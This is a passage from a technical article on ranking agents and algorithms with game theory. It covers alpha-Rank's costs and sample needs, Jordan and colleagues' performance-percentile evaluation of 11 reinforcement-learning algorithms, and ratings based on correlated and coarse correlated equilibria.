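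They estimate that just building the chain for 20 players with 8 strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars, but their own operation count, processor speed and hourly price give about 72,000 dollars. Memory is a more serious obstacle. The chain would have about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ states with 141 possible transitions each, and storing these transitions at four bytes apiece would take about 650 million terabytes.

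Yang and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. Their solver finds the stationary distribution by sampling one combination at a time, so it doesn't store the whole chain. A second technique starts with a few strategies per player and adds others only when they are best responses to the current top combination. On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the solver was about 1,000 times as fast as the OpenSpiel version. They also applied their approach to a model of magnetism with about 33 million combinations. The worst-case running time remains exponential.

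The objection matters little for most benchmarks. An agent-versus-task game always has two players, so 20 agents and 54 Atari games produce only 1,080 combinations. In games with many players, any method that needs the complete payoff table requires the same work to fill it in.

### Noisy payoffs

A large $\alpha$ makes the ranking sensitive to small errors in match results and benchmark scores, which are averages over a limited number of runs. Alpha-Rank's scores change abruptly in the same example as Nash averaging's, where A beats B, B beats C, and A and C are almost even. Each agent gets one third if C is slightly ahead of A, but A gets everything if A is slightly ahead.

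Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how much data is enough. In the limit of infinite $\alpha$, the ranking is right as long as every arrow in the response graph points the right way. Suppose that payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, and that every switch by a single player changes that player's payoff by at least $\Delta$. With $|S|$ combinations and $K$ players, the whole graph is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of games played for each combination exceeds

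$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2} \ln \frac{2|S|K}{\delta}$$

For ten agents in a two-player game, with win rates as payoffs and 90 per cent confidence, this comes to about 6,600 games per combination if the smallest difference is ten percentage points, and about 660,000 if it is one percentage point. Fewer games may be enough in practice, but if there is an exact tie, no number of games is guaranteed to be enough.

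For finite $\alpha$, the guarantee is much too loose to be practical. In simulations based on the soccer and Kuhn poker data, around a thousand games per combination gave reasonably accurate masses. Smaller values of $\alpha$ needed fewer games.

Playing every combination equally often is wasteful, because some comparisons are clear after a few games. Rowland and colleagues designed an algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, that keeps a confidence interval for each payoff. Once the intervals of two payoffs no longer overlap, it treats that comparison as settled and uses further games for the others. In randomly generated games, a version with less strict intervals needed about a tenth as many games as the other versions and still got most arrows right.

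On the soccer data, the stricter versions of the algorithm reached their limit of 100,000 games before settling all 900 comparisons among the ten agents. Requiring more confidence sometimes led to more wrong arrows, because the algorithm used most of its games on a few nearly even match-ups and left few for the rest.

Rowland and colleagues also show how to turn uncertainty about payoffs into a range for each mass. They find the response graphs within the confidence intervals that make the mass largest and smallest. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* uses a simpler method, resampling the match records many times and recomputing the masses each time. Either method shows whether a lead is larger than the noise, which a single list of masses can't show.

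### Recent uses

In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, Koliou and Vouros (2025) used alpha-Rank to find playing styles that work well together. In their game, two agents colour the blocks of a grid and try to avoid giving neighbouring blocks the same colour. They trained agents in 11 styles, such as preferring warm colours or large blocks, and simulated each pair of styles 5,000 times.

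At $\alpha = 2$, the top pair had a mass of 0.42. It combined an agent that preferred warm colours and small blocks with one that preferred cool colours and large blocks. At higher values of $\alpha$, this pair received all the mass. This makes sense because the two agents rarely compete for the same block or colour.

However, Koliou and Vouros also report that this pair is not a Nash equilibrium of their payoff table. The two claims can't both be true of the same table, because a sink component with a single combination is always a Nash equilibrium. Rounding may explain the contradiction. The first player's best and worst styles had average payoffs of 3.18 and 3.13, so very small differences could decide which way an arrow points.

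Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, applied alpha-Rank on a much larger scale. They had a language model write and improve game-playing search algorithms, then compared the results with 15 established algorithms on more than 400 games. Alpha-Rank ordered the 16 competitors within each game. A voting method called Soft Condorcet Optimization then treated each game's ranking as a ballot and combined the ballots into overall ratings.

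The new algorithms had the highest average rating in all four groups of games. On the 50 games used during development, they ranked above PUCT, the standard search method used as the reference, in 65 per cent of games. In the 17 games where neural networks guided the search, the figure was 53 per cent, which is too close to 50 per cent to show a difference. Li and colleagues applied alpha-Rank to each game separately and combined the results by voting, so this final comparison didn't need a common scale for scores from different games. They had used such a scale during development to judge candidate algorithms across games.

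## Alpha-Rank applied to 11 learning algorithms on 15 environments

Alpha-Rank's developers tested it on agents that play one another. In 2020, Jordan and colleagues used it to compare 11 reinforcement-learning algorithms across 15 environments, simulated problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. They wanted to know which algorithms perform well across a wide variety of environments with little or no tuning for each one. In the agent-versus-task game, the algorithms are the agents and the environments are the tasks.

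### Scoring algorithms without tuning

Most learning algorithms have settings called hyperparameters, such as the step size, which controls how much each new experience changes what the algorithm has learned. Researchers usually try many settings on an environment and keep the best. They then run the algorithm several more times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

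Jordan and colleagues object that this procedure hides the effort of tuning. An algorithm that works only after a long search can beat one that works straight away. In the extreme, someone could treat everything an agent has to learn as a hyperparameter, and the tuning would do all the learning. The procedure also understates the uncertainty, because the reported spread covers the final runs but not the luck in finding the settings.

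An earlier remedy by William Dabney repeats the whole search many times and averages over every setting tried. If each search tries 50 settings, one score takes 50 runs. Jordan and colleagues need only one run per score. They require each algorithm to be completely defined, meaning that the algorithm can run on a new environment given only basic facts such as the number of possible actions. To complete the definitions of existing algorithms, they drew the hyperparameters at random from fixed ranges before each run. On the simplest environments, for example, most step sizes could fall anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1.

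A bad draw counts against the algorithm because it shows that nobody yet knows how to choose the setting automatically. The ranking applies to each algorithm together with its ranges, and Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that their experience influenced those ranges.

### Objections to the usual scales

The environments have very different scoring ranges, so the scores need a common scale. Jordan and colleagues criticized each existing option.

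Performance ratios divide an algorithm's mean score by a reference algorithm's, and changing the reference can reverse the ranking, as in the Atari example. Taking the geometric mean prevents this, but two other problems remain. First, the ratio depends on where the scale starts. If scores run from 1,000 to 1,001, the best algorithm's ratio to the worst is only 1.001, but if they run from 0 to 1, the ratio can be enormous. Second, using the ratio assumes that equal gains in score are equally difficult, which is false for a game such as Super Mario, where the score doesn't rise evenly as a player improves.

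Min-max scaling converts each score to its position between a minimum, set to 0, and a maximum, set to 1. If these are the lowest and highest possible scores, typical results from different environments can cluster at opposite ends of the scale. Jordan and colleagues give an example in which scores on one environment run from −100 to 10 and a random player gets about 0, which scales to 0.91. On another, scores run from 10 to 1,000 and a random player gets about 20, which scales to 0.01.

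If the range instead runs from the worst to the best tested agent, as in the Atari re-analysis, an outlier can distort the scale. Suppose three algorithms score 60, 80 and 100, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. If someone adds an algorithm that scores −900, their scores become 0.96, 0.98 and 1, and the environment looks easy.

Policy percentiles, also from Dabney, give the share of randomly chosen policies (rules for choosing actions) that score no higher than the algorithm. This scale reflects difficulty, since a high percentile means that random search rarely does as well. But most random policies are so bad that nearly every trained algorithm has a percentile close to 1.

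In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues proposed comparing algorithms by the probability that one outperforms another on a given environment. Jordan and colleagues find this measure intuitive and easy to estimate, but object that it ignores the size of the difference. If one algorithm always scores 1.0, its probability of outperforming another is 1 whether the other always scores 0.99 or always scores 0.

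### Performance percentiles

Jordan and colleagues' own scale, the performance percentile, replaces Dabney's random policies with runs of a reference algorithm. Let $X_{ij}$ be the score of one run of algorithm $i$ on environment $j$. For a reference algorithm $k$, define

$$F_{kj}(x) = \Pr(X_{kj} \le x)$$

A run of algorithm $i$ that scores $x$ gets the percentile $F_{kj}(x)$, which is the share of the reference's runs that score no higher than $x$.

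Suppose four runs of the reference algorithm score 100, 200, 300 and 400. A run that scores 290 gets a percentile of 0.5. Raising the score to 310 adds 0.25, but raising it further to 390 adds nothing. Jordan and colleagues interpret a large rise in percentile as a difficult improvement, because the reference algorithm would need more luck to match it.

An algorithm's result against a reference is its average percentile, $\mathbf{E}[F_{kj}(X_{ij})]$. When the runs are independent, this simplifies to

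$$\mathbf{E}[F_{kj}(X_{ij})] = \Pr(X_{kj} \le X_{ij})$$

To see why, suppose a run of $i$ scores $x$. By definition, its percentile is the probability that a run of $k$ scores no higher than $x$. Averaging this probability over $i$'s possible scores gives the probability that a run of $k$ scores no higher than a run of $i$.

The average percentile is therefore the same as the probability of outperformance, which Jordan and colleagues had criticised, so their objection applies to both. For example, an algorithm that always scores 1.0 has an average percentile of 1 against one that always scores 0.99. A percentile tells us more about an individual run than a win or a loss does, but the game uses only the average. Jordan (2023) later noted the equality in the dissertation *Rigorous Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning* and called it a convenient property.

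So only the order of scores within an environment matters. Dividing the scores by ten thousand or taking their logarithms changes nothing, so no environment can dominate because of the scale of its scores. However, a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one if it occurs equally often.

### The game and its highest possible value

Jordan and colleagues use a zero-sum game to choose the reference algorithm and the weight of each environment. One player picks an algorithm $i$, and the other picks an environment $j$ and a reference algorithm $k$. The first player receives $\mathbf{E}[F_{kj}(X_{ij})]$. With 11 algorithms and 15 environments, the first player has 11 options and the second has 165, which makes 1,815 combinations.

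Leaving ties aside, the value of this game can't exceed one half. Suppose the first player chooses algorithms with probabilities $p$. The task player can pick any one environment $j$ and choose the reference with the same probabilities. The expected payoff is then

$$\sum_i \sum_k p_i\, p_k \Pr(X_{kj} < X_{ij}) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Both runs come from algorithms chosen in the same way, so they are equally likely to score higher. This means no mixture of algorithms can guarantee its player more than a one-half chance of the higher score.

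The value of the game reaches one half if a single algorithm has at least even odds against every other on every environment. It is lower when algorithms have different strengths. Suppose A outscores B in 80 per cent of runs on environment 1, and B outscores A in 80 per cent on environment 2. The task player does best by using A as the reference on environment 1 half the time and B on environment 2 the other half. Each algorithm then has a 50 per cent chance of winning when it faces itself and a 20 per cent chance when it faces the other, so the value is 0.35.

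A low score can mean that the opposition is strong, because the task player favours reference algorithms that do well on the chosen environment, and a weak algorithm rarely beats them.

### A damped version of alpha-Rank

Jordan and colleagues used alpha-Rank to find the weights, with two changes. The first avoids the usual search for a large enough $\alpha$. They argued that when the payoffs are estimates, the search's outcome depends on the sample, which could bias the result.

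They therefore set each transition to its limit for very large $\alpha$. For combinations $s$ and $s'$ that differ in one player's choice, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$C_{ss'} = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if the switching player gains} \\ \eta/50 & \text{if the payoff stays the same} \\ 0 & \text{if the switching player loses} \end{cases}$$

The population size is 50. One player can switch to 10 other options and the second player to 164, so there are 174 possible switches and $\eta = 1/174$.

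The second change keeps the walk from getting stuck in a sink component. It uses damping, a technique from PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. At each step, the walk follows $C$ with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise jumps to a combination chosen at random from all $n$:

$$\tilde{C}_{ss'} = \gamma\, C_{ss'} + \frac{1-\gamma}{n}$$

Jordan and colleagues set $\gamma = (n-1)/n$. With $n = 1{,}815$, the walk makes a random jump about once every 1,815 steps. These jumps guarantee a single stationary distribution.

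Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 would bring the result closer to that of the undamped walk, but would slow the calculation of confidence intervals. At the chosen value, the random jumps noticeably affect the result. Between two jumps, the walk tries any particular switch only about ten times on average. When a combination has just one improving switch, finding it takes 174 steps on average. Some of the weight therefore goes to combinations that the walk only passes through on its way back from a jump.

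The stationary distribution gives a probability $q_{jk}$ to each pair of environment and reference, after adding up over the first player's choices. The score of algorithm $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \sum_k q_{jk}\, \mathbf{E}[F_{kj}(X_{ij})]$$

This ranks algorithms by their expected score rather than by their alpha-Rank mass. The same weights apply to every algorithm, including those the first player rarely picks.

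### Confidence intervals for the scores

Errors in the measured payoffs affect a score in two ways, because the weights also depend on the payoffs. Jordan and colleagues developed a method called performance bound propagation (PBP) to account for both. It has four steps:

1. Put an error band around each curve $F_{ij}$. There are 165 of them, one for each algorithm on each environment.
2. Use the bands to find the lowest and highest plausible value of each payoff.
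3. Find the possible range of each transition probability. If the new payoff is certainly higher than the old one, the probability is $\eta$. If it is certainly lower, the probability is zero. If the ranges overlap, it can be anything from zero to $\eta$.
4. Search all the transition matrices within these ranges for the lowest and highest score that each algorithm could have.

For $T$ runs per curve and an overall error rate of $\delta$, the band in the first step extends above and below the measured curve by

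$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 165/\delta)}{2T}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 2.1 percentage points for 10,000 runs per curve, 21 for 100 and 66 for 10. A payoff depends on two curves, so its error can be about twice as large, and with 10 runs per curve almost nothing is certain.

Jordan and colleagues prove that all the intervals contain the true scores at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof's only assumption about the shape of the score distributions is that the scores have known limits. This guarantee makes the intervals wide, because the last step sets every uncertain transition to the value most extreme for the algorithm in question.

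They also tried two narrower kinds of interval. PBP-t calculates the payoff ranges from Student's t-distribution, which requires stronger assumptions about the shape of the data. The bootstrap resamples the recorded runs 10,000 times and recalculates the scores each time. With 10,000 original runs per pair, this could take more than four hours.

### Which algorithms came out on top

The test included three established algorithms, each in three versions. Sarsa(λ) and Q(λ) learn how good each action is, while actor-critic (AC) also learns a policy directly. The base version draws its step size at random from a range. The "-s" version adjusts that range to the number of parameters, and "Parl2" uses a method of Dabney's to set the step size automatically. The other two algorithms were NAC-TD, a variant of actor-critic, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much the policy changes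 at each update.

Eight of the 15 environments were simple tasks of reaching a goal, four on square grids and four along chains. The other seven were Cart-Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and four versions of a pinball task. Jordan and colleagues ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each environment, or 1.65 million runs in all. Each run's score was its average reward over all of training, so it depended on how quickly the algorithm learned as well as how good its final policy was.

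| Algorithm | Score | 95% interval from PBP |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 0.462 | 0.390 to 0.554 |
| Q-Parl2 | 0.437 | 0.378 to 0.563 |
| AC-Parl2 | 0.158 | 0.077 to 0.313 |
| Sarsa(λ)-s | 0.093 | 0.034 to 0.228 |
| AC-s | 0.085 | 0.031 to 0.215 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 0.083 | 0.029 to 0.202 |
| AC | 0.079 | 0.028 to 0.203 |
| Q(λ)-s | 0.069 | 0.024 to 0.197 |
| Q(λ) | 0.064 | 0.021 to 0.178 |
| NAC-TD | 0.052 | 0.018 to 0.164 |
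| PPO | 0.051 | 0.017 to 0.175 |

The intervals for the top two algorithms overlap each other but lie above all the others. The remaining nine algorithms could be in almost any order.

The scores mean that if an environment and a reference algorithm are chosen with the probabilities $q$, and PPO and the reference are each run once, PPO does at least as well as the reference about 5 per cent of the time.

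Sarsa-Parl2 led because it had the highest mean score on 12 environments and the second highest on the other three. Q-Parl2's result is more surprising. It was first or second on ten environments but last on three of the four pinball tasks, where its mean was roughly half of Sarsa-Parl2's or less. Its score of 0.437 suggests that those tasks had little influence on its ranking. The grids and chains, where Q-Parl2 did well, are close variants of one another, and alpha-Rank's weights can depend on how many such variants a test includes.

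PPO's last place is much less meaningful. Its average position across the 15 environments is 7.3, compared with 9.9 for NAC-TD, which was last on ten of them. Their scores differ by only 0.0008, far less than the uncertainty. The versions of PPO tested also had random settings and used simple linear functions instead of neural networks, so we can infer little from the result about a tuned PPO with a large network.

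Jordan and colleagues found that all the algorithms came close to the best possible performance with good settings. They differed mainly in how often they failed. Versions with Parl2 had a large lead because their estimates rarely diverged.

They also observed that Sarsa(λ) scored above Q(λ), and suggested that this might be because Sarsa(λ) is guaranteed to converge with linear functions, while Q(λ) can diverge. The individual results support part of this explanation, since the base version of Sarsa(λ) was clearly ahead on all four pinball tasks, which use linear functions, but the two were indistinguishable on the grids and chains, which don't.

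### Testing the intervals

Jordan and colleagues tested how often each kind of interval fails by repeating a smaller evaluation, of four algorithms on nine environments, 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. An interval method with 95 per cent confidence should fail in at most 5 per cent of repetitions. The table gives each method's failure rate and the share of the six pairs of algorithms it could tell apart.

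| Runs per pair | PBP: failed | PBP: told apart | PBP-t: failed | PBP-t: told apart | Bootstrap: failed | Bootstrap: told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11.2% | 11% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% | 37% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 8.4% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 5.7% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 33% | 0.3% | 83% | 6.9% | 83% |

PBP never failed, but it needed 10,000 runs to distinguish any algorithms. The bootstrap found differences with far fewer runs but failed too often at every sample size. Jordan and colleagues recommend PBP-t with between 1,000 and 10,000 runs.

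A programming error made the step sizes of the Parl2 versions ten times too small in this test. As a result, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2 performed almost identically, and no method could tell apart more than five of the six pairs (83 per cent). The error doesn't undermine the comparison of interval methods, since all three used the same data, but the algorithms differed slightly from those in the main ranking.

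### Why alpha-Rank instead of a linear program

The difficulty of computing Nash equilibria can't explain the choice of alpha-Rank here, because an agent-versus-task game always has two players and is zero-sum. Writing $z_{ijk}$ for $\mathbf{E}[F_{kj}(X_{ij})]$, a linear program finds the task player's equilibrium weights:

$$\min_{q,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j,k} q_{jk}\, z_{ijk} \le v \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{j,k} q_{jk} = 1, \qquad q_{jk} \ge 0$$

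The program finds the weights that minimize the highest score. With 165 weights and 11 algorithms, the problem is small enough for any ordinary computer.

Jordan and colleagues chose alpha-Rank because it let them compute both the weights and the confidence intervals efficiently. The confidence intervals were the main advantage. Rowland and colleagues had shown how to carry uncertainty about payoffs through to alpha-Rank's masses, and PBP builds on their work. Damping also ensures that each set of payoffs has only one solution, whereas a zero-sum game can have several equilibria that give different scores to the weaker algorithms.

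Jordan and colleagues wanted the game to produce weights that counter each algorithm's strengths without favouring any of them. The linear program does this by choosing weights that make the top score as low as possible, but alpha-Rank's weights are not guaranteed to minimise it. Sarsa-Parl2 leads with 0.462 under alpha-Rank's weights, so the value of the game for the measured payoffs is at most 0.462 and could be lower.

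Alpha-Rank's advantage for confidence intervals is also limited. A bootstrap can recalculate alpha-Rank or solve a new linear program for each resample, so only PBP's guaranteed intervals depend on alpha-Rank, and those were too wide to distinguish most of the algorithms. When Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Position*, they defined the weights as the solution of the max-min problem, which makes them Nash weights, and used the bootstrap for most of their intervals.

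### How many runs such a ranking needs

In the 2024 study, Jordan and colleagues ran eight of the algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 environments and treated the results as ground truth. From these runs they drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm-environment pair, and calculated bootstrap intervals. The scores measured the final policy's performance instead of average performance over training.

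With performance ratios and 100 runs per pair, the average interval was 0.183 wide using the game's weights and 0.150 wide using equal weights. Both are wide for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. The game's weights add uncertainty because they are also estimates. Jordan reports that with the 2020 combination of performance percentiles and the game's weights, the bootstrap failed too often until there were 1,000 runs per pair.

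Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per pair. It took more runs when the leading algorithms were similar and fewer when the test included more environments. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs. They expect a benchmark with the game's weights to need 1,000 or more, unless one algorithm is better than the others in every environment. Many well-known papers in the field used one to five runs.

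Doing more runs does not determine which scale to use. The ranks below for the eight algorithms all come from the game's weights, and only the scale differs.

| Algorithm | Rank with performance percentiles | Rank with performance ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 1 | 2 |
| Q-Parl2 | 2 | 8 |
| AC-Parl2 | 3 | 3 |
| AC-s | 5 | 1 |
| NAC-TD | 7 | 4 |

Q-Parl2 falls from second place to last when the scale changes, because a different scale gives the game different payoffs. Here the choice of scale matters more than the difference between 100 and 1,000 runs, and no confidence interval reflects that choice.

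Jordan estimates how long it would take to evaluate five algorithms on ten environments, with 50 runs of each algorithm on each environment, using a 12-core desktop computer. The evaluation would take 3.5 hours if each run took one minute, and about 35 days if each took four hours. With 1,000 runs instead of 50, the evaluation with four-hour runs would take almost two years. Jordan doubts that many researchers will adopt the 2020 procedure, because it needs so many runs and has so many unfamiliar parts.

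Recent work on other problems also finds that a handful of runs is too few. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports confidence intervals of about ±90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of five percentage points from reinforcement learning takes about 16 seeds for each of the two methods compared, and detecting a gain of two points takes about 99. These estimates do not include the extra uncertainty that arises when weights come from a game.

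*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for comparing algorithms with fewer runs. This measure leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, so it varies less from sample to sample. Jordan objects that it discards the worst runs, which matter most to someone who needs a reliable algorithm. In the 2020 experiment, failed runs accounted for much of the difference between the algorithms.

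Another way is to choose each new run based on what earlier runs left uncertain. Rowland and colleagues' algorithm does this for alpha-Rank by concentrating on unsettled comparisons. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, instead choose the runs that should reveal most about the final ranking, so they can ignore comparisons that don't affect it. Jordan and colleagues mention adaptive sampling as an option, but warn that using the results to decide when to stop can bias those results unless the analysis accounts for it.

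Jordan and colleagues themselves concluded in 2024 that a benchmark shouldn't be the only evidence for an algorithm. Of 144 reinforcement-learning papers with experiments at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 131 compared performance and only 51 included an experiment on how an algorithm works. Such experiments can answer narrower questions with fewer runs. In one, Jordan and colleagues had agents begin each attempt in places the agents had rarely visited. Using 100 runs on a single environment of four connected rooms, they found that this improved the agents' choices throughout the rooms, not only along the usual route to the goal.

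## Correlated equilibria as the basis for ratings

Alpha-Rank avoids the difficulties of Nash equilibria in general games by not using equilibria. In 2022, Marris and colleagues kept equilibria but dropped the requirement that players randomise independently, which makes them much easier to compute in games with several players. In the agent-versus-task game, however, their method reduces to Nash averaging.

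### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium (CE) in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions, one per player, from a joint distribution that every player knows, then privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a CE if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

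UPC's lecture slides *Solution concepts* (2026) give an example of two drivers who meet at a crossing. The first number in each cell is the row driver's payoff.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Go** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver tosses a coin, so they crash a quarter of the time and get 2.5 each on average. A fair traffic light, which is equally likely to show green to either driver and shows red to the other, raises the average to 3 each. A driver who sees red knows that the other is going, so disobeying would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. A driver who sees green would lose 1 by stopping.

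In general, let $\sigma$ be the joint distribution, $a_p$ the choice recommended to player $p$, and $a_{-p}$ the choices of everyone else. Player $p$'s payoff is $G_p$. Then $\sigma$ is a CE if, for every player, every recommendation $a_p$ and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_{a_{-p}} \big[ G_p(b, a_{-p}) - G_p(a_p, a_{-p}) \big]\, \sigma(a_p, a_{-p}) \le 0$$

The bracket is what the player gains by disobeying, and the sum weights it by what the others may have been told.

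Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because when players randomise independently, a player learns nothing about the others from its own recommendation and so has no reason to disobey it. Not every CE is a Nash equilibrium. The traffic light, for example, is an even mixture of the two Nash equilibria in which one driver goes, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium itself. The inequalities that define a CE are linear in $\sigma$, so any mixture of CEs is also a CE, which makes CEs easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

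### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker condition in 1978. Each player must decide before seeing the recommendation, and can either promise to follow it or commit to one fixed choice. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if nobody gains by committing to a fixed choice. For every player and every fixed choice $b$,

$$\sum_{a} \big[ G_p(b, a_{-p}) - G_p(a) \big]\, \sigma(a) \le 0$$

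Adding up the CE inequalities over all recommendations gives the CCE inequality, so every CE is a CCE. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CE. If every player has only two strategies, the CEs and the CCEs are the same.

Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, a review of Aumann's paper, reproduce an example from Moulin and Vial in which they differ:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
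|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only CE is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. If the mediator instead picks one of the three cells on the diagonal with equal probability, each player gets 4 on average. The best fixed choice yields only 8/3, so this is a CCE. It isn't a CE, because a row player told to play Bottom knows the other player was told to play Right, and would get 4 instead of 2 by switching to Top.

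A CCE requires fewer inequalities than a CE, 20 instead of 380 for a player with 20 strategies. CCEs also overcome the objection that learning players may never reach an equilibrium. Many learning rules guarantee that, in the long run, no fixed choice would have done noticeably better than the player's actual choices. If all players use such rules, the distribution of their past play approaches the set of CCEs.

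### From an equilibrium to a payoff rating

Marris and colleagues rate a strategy by its expected payoff, given that the player has been told to use it:

$$r_p(a_p) = \sum_{a_{-p}} G_p(a_p, a_{-p})\, \sigma(a_{-p} \mid a_p)$$

If the players choose independently, the condition makes no difference, and the formula gives the expected payoff that Nash averaging uses. The condition can change ratings a lot when the players' choices are correlated. Under the traffic light, Go gets a rating of 5 and Stop a rating of 1, although both average 2.5 against a driver who chooses at random. Go rates higher because the light recommends it only when the other driver stops, so the rating partly measures the circumstances in which a strategy is used.

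The same happens in Bach or Stravinsky, a version of Battle of the Sexes with two concerts. The payoffs are 3 and 2 if the players meet at Bach, the first player's favourite, 2 and 3 if they meet at Stravinsky, and 0 for both if they miss each other. If the players always meet, half the time at each concert, the first player's ratings are 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise independently, they often miss each other, and both choices are rated 1.2.

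A game usually has infinitely many CCEs, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues replace the zero on the right of the CCE inequality with a tolerance $\epsilon$, the most that any player may gain by committing to a fixed choice. Their rule has two steps:

1. Find the smallest tolerance, $\epsilon^{\min}$, for which some distribution satisfies every inequality.
2. Set the tolerance just above $\epsilon^{\min}$, and take the distribution with the highest entropy.

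The smallest tolerance can be negative, meaning that any player who switched to a fixed choice would do strictly worse. At the crossing, the traffic light gives each driver an average payoff of 3, while always going or always stopping gives 2.5, so the tolerance is −0.5. No other distribution has a tolerance this low, so the rule selects the fair traffic light.

Marris and colleagues argue that an equilibrium near the smallest tolerance tends to have high payoffs, which matters in games that reward coordination. They chose to maximize entropy because the most evenly spread distribution makes the fewest assumptions. This distribution is also unique, and for any tolerance above the minimum it gives every combination of strategies some probability.

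### Strategies that nobody plays

The last property is necessary because the payoff rating is undefined for a strategy with zero probability. Suppose agent A beats B and C, and B beats C. An exact equilibrium puts all the probability on A, so B and C have no ratings, even though B is better than C. With a tolerance slightly above the minimum, every agent has some probability of being played and so gets a rating. As alternatives, Marris and colleagues mention giving unplayed strategies the lowest payoff in the game, or removing the dominating strategies and rating the rest separately.

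When the tolerance is barely above the minimum, the probabilities of weak strategies can be so small that rounding errors distort their ratings. A larger tolerance avoids this and moves the ratings towards plain means. Once the tolerance is large enough to allow the uniform distribution, the entropy rule selects it, and each strategy's rating becomes its plain mean. For a CCE, this happens when the tolerance equals the plain mean of the player's best strategy minus the average over all strategies. Marris and colleagues divide the tolerance by this amount to get a scale on which 0 stands for an equilibrium and 1 for the plain mean.

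In the three-task example, the agents' plain means are 86, 85 and 84, so the agent player needs a tolerance of 1. The task player's hardest task has a mean score of 84, one below the overall average of 85, so the task player also needs a tolerance of 1. The ratings at three tolerances are as follows.

| Tolerance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain mean) | 86 | 85 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 85 | 84.6 |
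| Approaching 0 | 85.06 | 85 | 85.06 |

Agent C overtakes B somewhere between the last two rows, so an evaluator's choice of an intermediate tolerance can change the ranking. Marris and colleagues recommend a larger tolerance when the payoffs are noisy, because a small change in payoffs can greatly change the set of equilibria.

### A dominated strategy can come out ahead

If one strategy does at least as well as another whatever the opponents do, a sensible rating should not place it lower. Marris and colleagues prove that ratings based on Nash equilibria and on maximum-entropy CEs meet this condition. They give no such proof for CCEs, which they recommend, and ratings based on CCEs can violate the condition in a slightly modified version of Moulin and Vial's game.

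If the two payoffs of 2 are changed to 3.5, Top still beats Bottom against every column, by 3 to 1, 1 to 0 and 4 to 3.5. When both players have the same tolerance, its smallest feasible value is about −1.83, and the only distribution that achieves this puts one third on each diagonal cell. The row player's ratings are then 3 for Top, 7 for Middle and 3.5 for Bottom, so Bottom ranks above Top.

This is possible because the rating compares the two strategies in different situations. The mediator recommends Bottom only when the other player is choosing Right, where Top would have scored 4. A CCE allows such a recommendation because the player must accept or reject the whole arrangement in advance, and the high payoff from Middle makes accepting worthwhile.

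### Examples and experiments

Marris and colleagues first applied the method to a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, whose payoffs are win probabilities. Rock always beats Scissors, Paper beats Rock 80 per cent of the time, and Scissors beats Paper 70 per cent of the time.

| | Equilibrium probability | CCE rating | Payoff rating under alpha-Rank | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
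| Paper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The CCE ratings are equal even though the probabilities aren't. Alpha-Rank spreads its mass equally over the three strategies, so expected payoffs under its distribution match the unweighted means. This comparison is a little unfair to alpha-Rank because it normally ranks strategies by mass, which would also have given a three-way tie.

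A second example combines two such cycles. If both players choose from the first cycle, they get the payoffs above, and if both choose from the second, they get half as much. If they choose from different cycles, they get nothing. The CCE rating is 0.5 for each strategy in the first cycle and 0.25 for each in the second. Correlation allows the players to use both cycles while always choosing from the same one. One Nash equilibrium, which Marris and colleagues used for comparison, never uses the second cycle and so rates its strategies 0.

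#### Football clubs

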